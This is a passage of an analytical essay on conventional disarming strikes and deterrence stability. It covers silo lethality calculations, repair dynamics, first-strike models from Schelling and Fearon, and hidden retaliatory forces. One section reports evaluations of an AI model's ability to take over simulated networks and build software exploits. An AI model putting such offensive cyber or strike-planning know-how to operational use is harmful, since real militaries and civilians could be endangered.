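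These attacks work at different speeds. Bombing civilians takes a long time to affect a war, if it helps at all, and an army can fight for a while on the supplies it already has. Counterforce works almost at once if it succeeds. The disarming strike described in The Strategist uses elements of every type of attack on Hoffmann's list except attacks on civilians, but whether it works quickly depends mainly on paralysing the enemy by breaking a few vital parts. Hoffmann could think of no case in which this approach had worked.

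Hoffmann's best example of destroying an army's equipment outright is Desert Storm, the American-led campaign against Iraq in 1991. In about four weeks of bombing, the attackers destroyed 35 to 46 per cent of Iraq's heavy equipment and lost very little themselves. Although this was an extraordinary success against a far weaker enemy, more than half the equipment survived. Hoffmann also thinks cruise and ballistic missiles cost too much for this job. Bombs, rocket artillery and cheap drones could do it for less, but only for an attacker that already controls the air or the ground nearby.

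China nevertheless plans for something like the disarming strike. Its military writers describe war as a clash between systems and want to destroy the parts that hold the enemy's system together. China's Rocket Force has up to 850 land-based launchers and 2,200 conventional missiles for this and other tasks. Missiles fired at headquarters in the first hours of a war could not be used later to support a landing on Taiwan, so Chinese leaders might have to choose between a first strike meant to paralyse the enemy and a long campaign.

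Israel's attack on Iran in June 2025 came closer to the result described in The Strategist. *Conventional Long-range Strike, Defense, and Strategic Effects*, an essay in the newsletter Strategic Simplicity, says it devastated Iran's command system, missile infrastructure and air defences in twelve days and broke Iran's will to continue. To do this, Israel used long-range missiles and also sent aircraft some 2,000 kilometres to drop precision bombs. Such flights would be much harder against Russian or Chinese air defences. The American and Israeli attacks of February 2026 were in some ways more destructive but did not make Iran give up. The essay attributes this to Iran having much more to lose, because the attackers were now trying to overthrow the regime. Iran was also able to hit American bases in the Gulf only eight months after the earlier campaign.

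### Airfields, headquarters, depots and launchers

Airfields are easy to find, but it is hard to keep them shut because engineers can fill runway craters while the aircraft fly from somewhere else. An article in War on the Rocks describes how Ukraine has limited the lasting effect of frequent Russian strikes through dispersal, deception and rapid repair, and Russia has adapted its own repair methods in response to Ukrainian attacks. Parked aircraft, like the E-3 that the US Air Force lost to Iran in 2026, are better targets than runways because engineers can't repair a burnt-out plane.

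Accurate missiles can now destroy some command bunkers that used to be safe from conventional attack, but depth still protects others. Fetter and Glaser's *Counterforce Revisited* (2005) found that American conventional weapons could destroy most of the targets that nuclear weapons could. The exceptions were moderately deep targets whose position the attacker knew precisely. Destroying a headquarters may not paralyse an army, because deputies can take over and units can act on orders they already have. Hoffmann judges that attacks on leaders in the wars of the 1990s had limited success, and the killing of Iran's leaders in 2026 did not stop its forces from firing.

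Depots, bridges and rail junctions cannot move, so an attacker can choose its aiming points years in advance. Allied bombing of German industry eventually had a major effect on the Second World War, but an army that has already moved its fuel and ammunition forward may be able to finish a short invasion before the loss of a factory affects it. An attacker that wants quick results should therefore hit supplies close to the front or weapons still in storage. Kaushal's RUSI paper *Conventional Prompt Strike in European Military Power* suggests that a Europe with many missiles but limited reconnaissance could target Russia's early-warning radars, interceptor aircraft bases and missile stores. Missile stores may be the most useful of these targets, because Russia could replace the missiles only as fast as its factories could build them.

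Mobile launchers are much harder to destroy, since the attacker has to find each one and hit it before it moves. In slides for the disarmament school ISODARCO, Plesch (2024) notes that American and allied forces struggled with this in Iraq, but he calls the advances in tracking over the following thirty years revolutionary. Ukraine says it has destroyed more than 1,000 Russian air-defence systems in nearly four years of war, and published images confirm more than 300. It reported over 100 of these hits in December 2025 alone, so the rate may be rising, but it is still far too slow for a disarming strike. The United States could use much more surveillance. In a 2013 study of American plans for fast conventional missiles, however, Acton estimated that the weapons would probably cost a few billion dollars and warned that the surveillance needed for some missions could cost far more.

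Missiles can sink a submarine in port, but at sea the attacker would first have to find it.

### Missile silos

A silo is a vertical shaft of concrete and steel with an armoured lid, built to protect the missile inside from a nuclear explosion nearby. It is the hardest of these targets to break open, but it cannot move and satellites can photograph it, so an attacker knows exactly where to aim.

Snyder (2024) argues in *Assessing the Lethality of Conventional Weapons against Strategic Missile Silos* that a conventional warhead can destroy a missile without breaking open its silo. A nuclear explosion can do this by shaking the ground so violently that the missile hits the silo walls. A conventional explosion on the surface is too brief to have the same effect, but a cruise missile that burrows several metres into the soil beside the silo might shake it just as hard. Snyder used data from a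 1957 nuclear test in Nevada to estimate how much shaking would destroy the missile, then calculated how close a conventional warhead would have to explode to cause that much.

For a Tomahawk, a cruise missile carrying about 450 kilograms of explosive, the answer is 8.9 metres from the centre of a typical Russian or Chinese silo. The chance that one missile lands close enough is

*P* = 1 − 0.5^*x*, where *x* = (*R*/*C*)².

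*R* is the distance at which the explosion is still lethal, and *C* is the radius within which half the missiles land. The US government says that *C* is less than 3 metres for its precision weapons. At 3 metres, *x* is about 8.9 and *P* is 99.8 per cent. For the smaller, air-launched JASSM, *P* is 92 per cent. Using the same method, Snyder calculates a *P* of 89 per cent for a 90-kiloton nuclear warhead on an American Trident missile, which is far more powerful but much less accurate.

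These results assume, among other things, that the warhead burrows deep enough before exploding and that the silo responds fully to a shock much shorter than a nuclear one. Nobody has published a test of such an attack on a real silo. Snyder tried to choose assumptions that would make the conventional weapon look worse, and also calculated a pessimistic case with *C* at 4 metres, in which the chance of success falls to 80 per cent for a Tomahawk and 59 per cent for a JASSM.

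Accuracy matters most. If jamming increased *C* to 10 metres, Snyder's formula would give a Tomahawk only a 42 per cent chance, and at 20 metres only 13 per cent. Both missiles can navigate without GPS, but Snyder could not establish exactly how accurate they would then be. A cage or extra layer of material that slowed the missile before it entered the ground might also save the silo.

The figures also leave out missiles that never arrive. As an illustration, suppose a country has 300 silos and its enemy fires two JASSMs at each. If all 600 arrive and each has a 92 per cent chance of success, about two silos survive. If air defences shoot down half the missiles, about 87 silos survive. Snyder finds it hard to say how many missiles would get through. He thinks a Russian S-400 battery can engage a low-flying missile only within about 40 kilometres, and that radars with a longer range might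 already be lost by that point in a war. But a Tomahawk needs more than an hour to fly 1,000 kilometres, so a government that detected a large attack might launch its own missiles before the Tomahawks arrived.

Hypersonic missiles would give much less warning, but their accuracy is less certain. Sanchez (2025), in *The Counter-Silo Capabilities of Conventional Prompt Strike Weapons*, found that American hypersonic missiles would be about as effective against silos as nuclear ballistic missiles if they met their accuracy goals. Sanchez's earlier thesis, *Conventional Precision-Guided Hypersonic Weapons* (2024), found that with the accuracy reportedly achieved by then, they might still match nuclear missiles, but only by attacking in a way that made them highly vulnerable to missile defences. Wright and Tracy found that hypersonic gliders seem to need to stay fast throughout their flight to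 evade defences. Snyder doubts that faster missiles are necessarily more dangerous, partly because earlier American designs for long-range gliders would have carried only 68 to 91 kilograms of explosive.

*Masters of the Air* (2024) makes the strongest claim, calling the evidence that the United States and its allies could destroy all of Russia's and China's strategic nuclear forces without using nuclear weapons "compelling – if not conclusive". Snyder's results make this more plausible for silos but don't cover submarines at sea or missiles on trucks. Plesch also lists locating mobile missiles and China's extensive hardening as obstacles, though he suggests that an attacker might only need to block a silo's exit. Snyder recalls that during the Cold War, the United States eventually tolerated the vulnerability of its silos because the rest of its arsenal was not vulnerable.

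Desmaele and Cooper cite both silo studies as support for the idea that conventional weapons can now achieve strategic effects comparable to those of nuclear ones. The studies support a narrower claim, because a conventional missile that can replace a nuclear warhead against a silo still cannot threaten to destroy a city. The capability is also not yet mutual. Snyder modelled American missiles, and doubts that Russia or China has enough comparable ones to threaten all the American silos. Russia has used up much of its stock in Ukraine. He expects both countries to have enough eventually.

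### How repairs change the result

The silo studies estimate the chance of destroying one target, but a disarming strike has to disable hundreds and keep them disabled. An example with invented numbers illustrates this.

A country has 500 important military targets, and its enemy has located 80 per cent of them. The enemy fires two weapons at each of these 400 targets. Each weapon has a 0.7 chance of disabling its target, and the two chances are independent. Both weapons therefore miss or fail 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 per cent of the time. The share of all targets disabled is

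0.8 × (1 − 0.3²) = 73 per cent,

or 364 targets, for 800 weapons.

If the defender then repairs half of the targets still disabled every ten days, 182 remain disabled after 10 days, 91 after 20 and about 46 after 30, which is 9 per cent of the original 500.

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Weapons used | Disabled at first | Still disabled after 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
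| Original example | 800 | 364 (73%) | 46 (9%) |
| Three weapons per target | 1,200 | 389 (78%) | 49 (10%) |
| Attacker locates 95% of targets | 950 | 432 (86%) | 54 (11%) |
| Two weapons at one target always succeed or fail together | 800 | 280 (56%) | 35 (7%) |
| Repairs take three times as long | 800 | 364 (73%) | 182 (36%) |
| A quarter of disabled targets are beyond repair | 800 | 364 (73%) | 125 (25%) |

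Firing a third weapon at every target takes 400 more weapons and disables only 25 more targets, so finding more targets is a much better use of effort. The fourth row matters because failures often have a common cause. If the target is a decoy, or jamming has thrown off the guidance, the second weapon will probably fail too.

Repairs make the biggest difference after a month. The attacker could hit the repaired targets again, but at two weapons per target, this would take 364 more weapons on day 10 and nearly as many on day 20. The attacker would do better to choose targets the defender can't repair, such as aircraft, ships and stored missiles.

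Whether 30 days is the right measure depends on what the attack is for. If an invader needs its airfields and headquarters for one decisive week, losing most of them that week may ruin the invasion, even if all of them work again a month later. Damage that lasts only a month therefore suits deterrence by denial, but it is much less frightening as a punishment.

The 800 weapons in the example are a realistic number for a very powerful state. The United States and Britain fired 789 Tomahawks in roughly the first 30 days of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to *Conventional Long-range Strike, Defense, and Strategic Effects*. A war against a great power would probably use up long-range weapons faster. Ukrainian intelligence reported in 2025 that Russia was firing them as fast as it could make them. Defenders run short of interceptors too. The United States reportedly used more than 200 to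 protect Israel during the twelve-day war in June 2025, and Israel probably used more than 100. If the defender runs out first, later attacks could do more damage than the opening one.

RUSI's *Net Assessment of Russian and NATO Capabilities in a Modern Strike Campaign* concludes that long-range strike affects deterrence and military competition more than it affects an actual war. That is encouraging for mutually assured debilitation as long as rivals continue to fear such strikes. But a war could show that the threat was weaker than it looked, as happened with the bombers of the 1930s.

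### What cyberattacks could add

While a missile needs a set of coordinates, a cyberattack needs access to the target's network, which the attacker usually has to gain long before the war by exploiting a software flaw or stealing a password. The attacker then has to plant code that goes unnoticed until it is used. Besides the problems Geist described, of unpredictable effects and routine patches, the defender can often restore its systems from backups. The attacker also may not know whether the attack has worked, since a radar that has stopped transmitting may only be switched off.

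About an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Russian hackers disabled thousands of modems on a satellite network run by the American company Viasat and used by the Ukrainian armed forces. They had already broken into the system that managed the modems. Although the attack was well timed, Ukrainian forces found other ways to communicate and stopped the advance on Kyiv.

Even if updates fix all of an army's software, attackers can still take over an account. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, 82 per cent of the intrusions detected in 2025 used no malware, and many attackers got in with stolen or leaked login details.

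AI has made some of this work much faster. On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company initially gave it only to selected organisations. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the institute's simulated company network from start to finish, which it did in three of ten attempts. The institute estimated that the 32-step attack would take a person 20 hours. At first the model could not finish Cooling Tower, a simulation that includes industrial control computers. The institute later reported that the version released in April had completed it in three of ten attempts, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

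The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June. It separated finding a flaw in software from building an exploit, a working method of attacking through the flaw. Epoch estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend at building exploits, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. It was less sure that the model had made a leap in finding flaws. In May, 21 major organisations recorded 262 per cent more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline, but some of the increase may reflect extra searching, for which Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* instead describes finding unknown flaws as the model's most significant advance.

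For a military attacker, faster exploit development may matter more, because losing an attack that took months to prepare to an update is less serious if a model can quickly build another. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic was most concerned by the model's ability to combine small footholds into a complete attack. But the same models help defenders. Epoch expects that widespread access to them would force organisations to fix flaws much faster, which would also shorten the useful life of a weapon that a state was saving for a war.

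The models still make mistakes. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, found that about 30 per cent of the flaws Mythos and two other models reported in its products were false alarms, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026), though the rate fell once the models had more information about the systems they were searching. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos found only one minor flaw. A false alarm wastes some of a software company's time, but many people could die if a general sent aircraft across a border relying on a cyberattack to blind an air-defence system, and the flaw it was meant to exploit did not exist.

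None of these tests shows that AI could disable a great power's military networks. The AI Security Institute gave the model access to simulated networks with no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. It said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. Military networks may also be cut off from the internet and run unusual software that outsiders cannot study. CSIS found that people still directed most of the work in real attacks. One person used AI tools to search hundreds of servers while breaking into nine Mexican government agencies, but directed every stage of the operation. People's role could shrink quickly, however, as CSIS also describes an espionage campaign, disclosed in November 2025, in which an AI agent reportedly did most of the tasks.

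The public evidence probably understates what is possible, because Anthropic released the modestly stronger Mythos 5 in June and governments do not publish what they can do to each other's networks. But a government planning its defence cannot count on a capability it hasn't tested against the real target, and testing it there would risk revealing it. For now, cyberattacks seem more useful for supporting missiles than replacing them. The U.S. Air Force doctrine manual *Strategic Attack* likewise combines them with air and space operations. Disabling a radar for 20 minutes would do little harm by itself, but a lot if bombers arrived in that time.

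The Strategist also mentions electromagnetic pulse weapons. A nuclear explosion high above the Earth could damage electronics across a continent, but a replacement for nuclear weapons cannot rely on one. Non-nuclear versions emit a burst of microwaves from a missile or aircraft. In a 2012 test in Utah, an American missile of this kind shut down computers in the buildings it flew past. Doubling the distance cuts the burst's intensity to about a quarter, and metal shielding can block much of it. Such a weapon might disable the electronics in one headquarters without killing the people inside, but it has to get close, and the attacker may have trouble confirming that it worked.

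### Whether such attacks would spare civilians

The Strategist expects AI to keep civilian casualties low, and Desmaele and Cooper expect precision missiles to minimise civilian harm. Such strikes would almost certainly harm fewer civilians than a nuclear war. A missile that hits an aircraft shelter or a remote ammunition store may kill nobody outside the base. But armies use the same power stations, railways and telephone networks as everyone else, so strikes on these could harm civilians too.

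Hoffmann notes that an attacker might hit an electricity grid either to slow arms production or to make civilians suffer. International law always forbids attacks on civilian objects, but it can permit an attack on infrastructure that directly contributes to the war effort, if the expected harm to civilians is not excessive. A legal strike that cuts off heating or running water causes civilians as much suffering as an illegal one that does the same.

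Cutting the power may also hurt civilians sooner than soldiers. Military bases and headquarters usually have generators and fuel, while most homes do not, and many water pumps and sewage works depend on the grid. In 1991 the American-led coalition knocked out most of Iraq's electricity, and water treatment and sewage systems failed across the country. The bombing also hurt Iraq's army, but the army had not needed the public grid to occupy Kuwait. Hoffmann writes that most scholars agree that hurting civilians has rarely made a government surrender and has often backfired.

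Cyberattacks could be less destructive, because an attacker might switch off a power station for six hours without damaging it. But their effects can spread to people who have nothing to do with the war. The attack on Viasat's network cut off remote monitoring of thousands of wind turbines in Germany. NotPetya, malicious software that Russia aimed at Ukraine in 2017, disrupted shipping and drug companies around the world.

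An attacker could spare power stations, water systems and civilian communications, but the damage would then be easier to recover from. Engineers can often repair a runway quickly, while large electrical transformers can take more than a year to replace. A government that wanted to threaten damage lasting longer than the few weeks in the example would therefore be tempted to target the grid.

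## Would each side gain by striking first?

The Strategist calls for the same kinds of weapon to do two jobs: paralyse an enemy's forces before they can attack, and survive an enemy's attack and retaliate. At the extreme these jobs are incompatible, because a side that can be completely disarmed can't count on retaliating. If each side could completely disarm the other, the outcome would depend on who struck first.

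The proposal can work only if a first strike would ruin the victim's ability to invade but leave most of its missiles and drones intact, and if those could ruin the attacker's ability to invade. Neither army could then conquer anything, so a government that foresaw this would have little reason to attack.

This middle condition has a nuclear version. War on the Rocks' *Two Myths about Counterforce* argues that the United States should stop aiming its nuclear weapons at Chinese and Russian nuclear forces, command systems and leaders, and aim at conventional forces and war industry instead. This would ease the pressure on China and Russia to use their nuclear weapons before losing them. A stable form of mutually assured debilitation would likewise have to spare the other side's means of retaliation. But The Strategist's targets include the leadership and communications the other side would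 need to order retaliation.

Even with a better list, an invader would badly want to destroy the missiles that could stop its invasion, so it would be tempted to ignore any rule about sparing them. It would also choose the day, so it could move its tanks out of barracks and its aircraft to spare airfields the night before, and retaliation would fall on half-empty bases. The victim might notice these moves, though, so the attacker would have to choose between protecting its own forces and surprising the enemy's.

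### How fear can start a war

The fear of a first strike can cause a war that neither side wants. *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958) examines how this might happen. In the version in *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) imagines a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. The burglar would rather leave quietly, and the householder would rather let him, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

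Schelling's rule for when fear justifies an attack compares two mistakes. A state can attack an enemy that was never going to attack, or it can wait for an attack that does come. If *p* is the chance of being attacked, the state does better to strike when

*p* / (1 − *p*) > cost of attacking needlessly / cost of waiting wrongly.

This gives the same thresholds as the earlier example based on Ellsberg's model. If peace is valued at 0, a disarming first strike at −20 and being struck first at −100, a needless attack leaves the state 20 worse off and wrongly waiting leaves it 80 worse off, so it attacks once the risk of being struck first exceeds 20 per cent. In a nuclear war the two losses are 95 and 5, so the threshold is 95 per cent.

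These figures apply only if a state that decides to attack always strikes first. If the enemy is also about to attack, the two strikes may cross. Suppose that outcome is worth −60. Being struck while waiting is then only 40 worse than attacking, so the state should hold back unless it puts the chance of being attacked above one in three. Strikes are quite likely to cross if both sides' missiles are ready to fire, so a threshold of 20 per cent is probably too low even for a good disarming weapon. The correct threshold would still be far below the nuclear one.

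Schelling found that fear of attack does not feed on itself between two calculating opponents, even though each knows that the other is afraid too. Suppose both governments know that each has a 5 per cent chance of attacking through accident or madness. That is below the 20 per cent that would make striking first worthwhile, so neither attacks on purpose. Each knows this about the other, so the fear adds nothing to the original risk. If one side's figure were 25 per cent, the other would strike to forestall it, the first would see this coming, and both would attack. In this model, the danger either stays at the original risk of accidents or becomes a certainty.

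The spiral returns when governments depend on imperfect warning systems. Radar operators who demand less evidence before raising an alarm are less likely to miss a bomber but more likely to mistake a seagull for one. A frightened government will accept more false alarms to miss fewer attacks. This makes it more likely to attack by mistake, which frightens the other government into accepting more false alarms too.

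As a rough example, suppose each side has a 5 per cent chance of attacking by mistake when it is calm, and adds half of the chance it sees of the other side attacking. The risk climbs from 5 to 7.5 to 8.75 per cent and settles at 10. If each side is more nervous and adds four-fifths, the risk rises towards 25 per cent. If each side would attack on purpose once the risk passed 20 per cent, both would do so before it reached 25.

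Mutually assured debilitation seems especially exposed to this problem, because the attack might last only minutes and begin with cyberattacks on the sensors meant to detect it. A blank radar screen may be caused by an enemy or a faulty cable. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) argues that the more nuclear powers trust their second-strike forces, the less likely they are to take dangerous risks with AI. If the same is true of conventional forces, a government with vulnerable missiles would also be under more pressure to let machines speed up its response.

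### When a peaceful bargain cannot hold

Schelling's two sides have nothing to gain from a war, but most governments that go to war are fighting over something. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) compares two states in a dispute to two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but prefers peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to leave him alone. Meeting often does not help either, because a gunslinger who is killed after trusting the other cannot punish the betrayal next time.

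Fearon turns this into a condition for peace. States A and B dispute a stake worth 1. A peaceful settlement gives A a share *x* and B the rest. Let *p*(first) be A's chance of winning a war if A moves first, and *p*(second) its chance if B moves first. Each state's cost of war is also expressed as a share of the stake.

By attacking, A can expect to gain *p*(first) minus its costs. It therefore keeps the peace only if

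*x* ≥ *p*(first) − cost to A.

When B attacks, B's chance of winning is 1 − *p*(second). B therefore keeps the peace only if 1 − *x* ≥ 1 − *p*(second) − cost to B, which is the same as

*x* ≤ *p*(second) + cost to B.

A settlement can satisfy both states only if A's minimum is no higher than B's maximum:

*p*(first) − *p*(second) ≤ cost to A + cost to B.

The left side is the advantage of moving first, and the right side is the two states' combined losses from the war. The table shows how they interact.

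| A's chance if A moves first | A's chance if B moves first | Cost of war to each side | Shares for A that keep the peace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | None |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.2 | 0.35 to 0.65 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.04 | None |

In the top row, A needs at least 0.6 of the stake to keep the peace, and B will concede at most 0.4. Both would still prefer an even split to war, since they cannot both move first, but neither can trust the other to honour the split. In the next row, war is just as damaging, but moving first gives much less of an advantage, and a wide range of settlements will hold.

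The third row has the same large first-strike advantage as the top row, but war would do enough harm to keep both sides from striking first. In the last row the advantage is small, but peace still fails because war would do so little harm.

The advantage of moving first can never be greater than 1. So if a war would do at least as much harm to the two sides combined as the whole stake is worth, some settlement always holds. A nuclear war meets this condition for almost any stake, provided each side could still fire back after being struck. A war of debilitation might not, because its advocates want it to do less damage. As the expected damage falls, peace depends more on forces that can survive a first strike.

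Schelling's calculation does not show this. Making war ten times less destructive for everyone does not change the threshold, because values of −2 and −10 give the same 20 per cent as −20 and −100. The threshold changes only if striking first spares a state a larger or smaller share of the damage. Less destructive war becomes a danger in itself once a government hopes to win something. As with Sauer's argument about credibility, the danger is greatest when the stakes are high. A war that did damage equal to a fifth of a country's value would destroy many times what a border district is worth, so a dispute over the district should be easy to settle.

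Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often rule out peace altogether. European leaders in July 1914 apparently held extreme views about the benefits of attacking first, but they had been at peace with the same weapons until then and worried about the advantage of striking first only late in the crisis. Fearon thinks such advantages narrow the range of possible settlements, which gives other causes of war more effect. In 1914, Austria, Germany and Russia took only a few steps to show they were serious before they were committed to fight. If their leaders had thought that defence had the advantage, they might have been able to bluff more before a war started.

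Fearon also describes how offensive weapons may make total victory and total defeat both more likely, and a draw less likely. A government that cares most about survival may then find war less attractive, whatever its average prospects. This is probably the best theoretical argument for The Strategist's claim that the prospect of paralysis would deter an aggressor. But the argument holds only if the aggressor also risks total defeat, which again requires the victim's missiles to survive.

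### Israel's air strike of June 1967

On the morning of 5 June 1967, Israel sent nearly all of its combat aircraft to attack Egypt's airfields, leaving about a dozen fighters to defend the whole country. Most of Egypt's aircraft were standing in the open. The Israelis bombed the runways to keep the aircraft from taking off, then destroyed the aircraft on the ground. Egypt lost roughly 300 aircraft, most of its air force, in about three hours. Israel attacked Jordanian and Syrian airfields later that day, and the war was over in six days.

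Israel's attack on Egypt's air force in June 1967 is probably the clearest modern example of a successful disarming attack with conventional weapons. It also fits the models well, because Israel had few airfields and so it too had a lot to lose by waiting. Egypt had moved troops into Sinai in May and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships, but historians still disagree about whether President Nasser meant to attack. By Schelling's rule, even a moderate chance of an Egyptian attack gave Israel enough reason to strike first if doing so made the difference between winning easily and possibly losing its air force.

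The strike did not paralyse Egypt's army in the way The Strategist describes. Israeli troops still had to defeat it in Sinai, although control of the air made this far easier. The strike's success also depended on how Egypt kept its aircraft. Over the next few years Egypt built concrete shelters for them, so in the 1973 war Israel could no longer destroy large numbers on the ground and had lost much of the advantage of striking first.

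Japan's attack on Russia in 1904 was a less complete success. Fearon notes that the Japanese chief of staff put the chance of victory at fifty-fifty if the attack began immediately. The Japanese navy surprised and damaged the Russian fleet at Port Arthur, but most of the ships survived. Japan won only after a year and a half of heavy fighting. A government can therefore think it worth striking first even when it does not expect to disarm its enemy.

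### Why pre-emptive wars are rare

Pre-emptive wars, which a state starts because it believes an enemy is about to attack, have been rarer than the models might suggest. According to the Carnegie Council, a 1995 study by the political scientist Dan Reiter found only three in the previous century: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea and the Six-Day War of 1967. The Council's explanation is that governments can rarely tell whether an enemy's preparations are aggressive or defensive.

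Lindley (2006), in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, gives a much higher figure, but it includes preventive wars, which states start because they fear a more distant threat or a loss of power. He estimates that about 29 per cent of 79 major wars between states from 1816 to 1997, or some 23 wars, were pre-emptive or preventive. His data do not record how soon the attacker expected trouble, so they cannot be used to separate the two types. His count is compatible with Reiter's if nearly all of the 23 wars were preventive.

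Reiter's finding is encouraging for mutually assured debilitation, and more relevant to it than most of the record of nuclear deterrence, because states fought these wars with conventional weapons. Governments have often had some advantage in moving first but have seldom attacked out of fear alone. One reason is that attacking first is politically damaging. In 1914 the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, worried that if Germany looked like the aggressor, it would lose support from Social Democrats at home and turn British opinion against it. On 6 October 1973, hours before Egypt and Syria attacked, Israel's chief of staff asked to strike first. Prime Minister Golda Meir refused, largely because she feared losing American help, even though Israel had gained enormously by striking first six years earlier.

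But ambiguous evidence restrains only a government that needs to be nearly certain before it attacks. One that would strike at a 20 per cent risk could act on very ambiguous evidence. The armies of 1914 also took days or weeks to mobilise, which left time for diplomacy, while missiles and cyberattacks leave almost none.

Pre-emptive wars may also have been rare simply because striking first has seldom offered a large advantage. Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War* argues that they are rare because the advantages of striking first seldom outweigh the losses from war. Mutually assured debilitation could both increase those advantages and reduce those losses. Reiter's count is weak evidence of how governments would behave under those conditions, because hardly any government has faced them.

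Preventive war may be the greater danger. Fearon argues that a declining state may attack because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. The rival might promise to make no new demands, but it cannot prove it will keep that promise when it no longer needs to. Powell (2006) finds the same mechanism behind preventive and pre-emptive war, because large, rapid shifts of power make agreements hard to keep. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Govind Pimpale warns that a large lead in AI could allow one nuclear power to disarm another. A lead that made only conventional disarming strikes possible would create a similar problem. A government that expected its rival to gain such a lead next year would have a reason to attack now, even if nobody was preparing to attack it.

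### Making a first strike less rewarding

Weapons that can hit only cities reassured Schelling, because they cannot reduce the enemy's ability to retaliate. Debilitation deliberately threatens military targets, so it has to reduce the temptation to strike first by making each side's strike force harder to destroy.

Dispersal is the most obvious way to do this. Suppose a state needs 800 surviving missiles to attack the 500 military targets in the earlier example, and each enemy missile has an even chance of destroying the site it is aimed at. If the state keeps 1,600 missiles at 160 sites, with ten at each, an enemy can expect to destroy half the missiles with 160 shots. If every missile has its own site, the enemy needs 1,600 shots to do the same.

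Larger numbers help too. With 3,200 dispersed missiles, the enemy has to destroy three-quarters of them to leave 800, which takes two shots at each, or 6,400. With 6,400 missiles, it has to destroy seven-eighths, which takes three shots at each, or 19,200. Schelling used this kind of arithmetic for nuclear missiles to show that an arms race can sometimes make a first strike less tempting. Larger arsenals also make cheating on a treaty harder, because a state would have to hide a huge number of extra missiles to gain a decisive advantage.

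The argument is weaker for conventional weapons. Even 3,200 conventional missiles would be far more than China's Rocket Force has. The arithmetic also assumes that the attacker cannot see which targets it has destroyed. If drones showed it which missiles had survived, it could fire again only at those, and destroying 2,400 of the 3,200 would take about 4,800 shots instead of 6,400. The extra missiles could destroy a neighbour's airfields as well as deter it, so the neighbour might not find them reassuring.

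Missile defences can discourage or encourage a first strike, depending on what they protect. Schelling thought a defence with an even chance of saving Chicago was a discouraging prospect, but one that saved a large part of the American retaliatory force might be enough to deter an attack. Interceptors around missile sites would do the same for a conventional force. Interceptors that protect the whole country, however, are more useful to a state that strikes first. If its enemy fired 1,600 missiles, 600 successful interceptions would stop 38 per cent of them. If a first strike had already destroyed half the missiles, the same 600 interceptions would stop 75 per cent of the rest. Russia fears the combination of American conventional missiles and missile defences for this reason.

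A state may even benefit from making its enemy safer. Schelling compares two rivals to business partners who do not quite trust each other and each keep a padlock on the vault that holds their money. If one partner cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it, because otherwise they cannot do business. Similarly, a rich state might gain by paying for a rival's better warning system, or by visibly reducing its own ability to attack by surprise. A rival that trusts its radar is less likely to fire because of a false alarm, though few governments would find such policies easy to explain to voters.

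Governments could also agree to limit strike forces that are powerful but easy to destroy, such as large missile bases near a border or ships that carry dozens of missiles each. Such a force is a tempting target, and its owner has a strong reason to fire early because the missiles may be destroyed before they can be used. Single launchers spread out far from the border are much less of a problem. Schelling suggested keeping the two sides' missiles far apart because distance made them less accurate. Modern guidance has reduced that effect, but distance still gives more warning.

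Limits like these would need inspections, which could undo some of the benefit of dispersal. To confirm that a rival has spread out its launchers, inspectors have to learn where at least some of them are, and their government could then aim at those.

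## Can a hidden threat deter?

A government that hides its launchers well enough to protect them also makes it harder for others to know they exist. According to The Strategist, though, an opponent should know that retaliatory forces are ready but be unable to find or neutralise them.

Nuclear powers have threatened retaliation from hidden submarines since about 1960, so the idea of a hidden deterrent is not absurd. But submarines are unusually easy to advertise without giving away their position, unlike many of the weapons in the proposal.

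### What an opponent would have to believe

A hidden force deters an opponent who believes five things:

- The force exists.
- It will work.
- The opponent cannot locate it.
- The opponent cannot defeat it in some other way, even knowing about it.
- Its owner intends it for retaliation.

It is easiest to show that weapons exist when they are large. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates Russia's arsenal from satellite photographs, official statements and treaty data. Under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, Russia reported 1,549 deployed warheads on 540 launchers in September 2022. Analysts could use such totals to estimate what each part of the force carried without learning where submarines were patrolling. A state could do something similar for drones by letting foreign officers count a shipment before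 it is hidden.

A state can show that a weapon works by testing it in public, but failed tests can also reveal weakness. On 12 May 2026 Russia released a video of its new Sarmat missile taking off from the north of the country, and the missile reportedly hit a test range about 5,700 kilometres away. This was its first known successful flight since April 2022, after numerous failures. Holmes (2020) points out in *Article Review 145* that crews who never practise with a secret weapon under realistic conditions may get poor results from it, or none. A public test of a drone would also reveal little about whether an identical one would work after three years in a shed with an ageing battery.

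No owner can prove that its force is impossible to find. The best evidence is that the opponent has failed to find it, and the owner may be wrong even about that. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) recounts that the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines during the 1960s. American leaders kept this secret because the Soviets might respond by making their submarines quieter. Soviet leaders were therefore relying on submarines that were less well hidden than they probably thought. A spy ring eventually told the Soviets, who took countermeasures, and the United States needed years to recover some of its ability.

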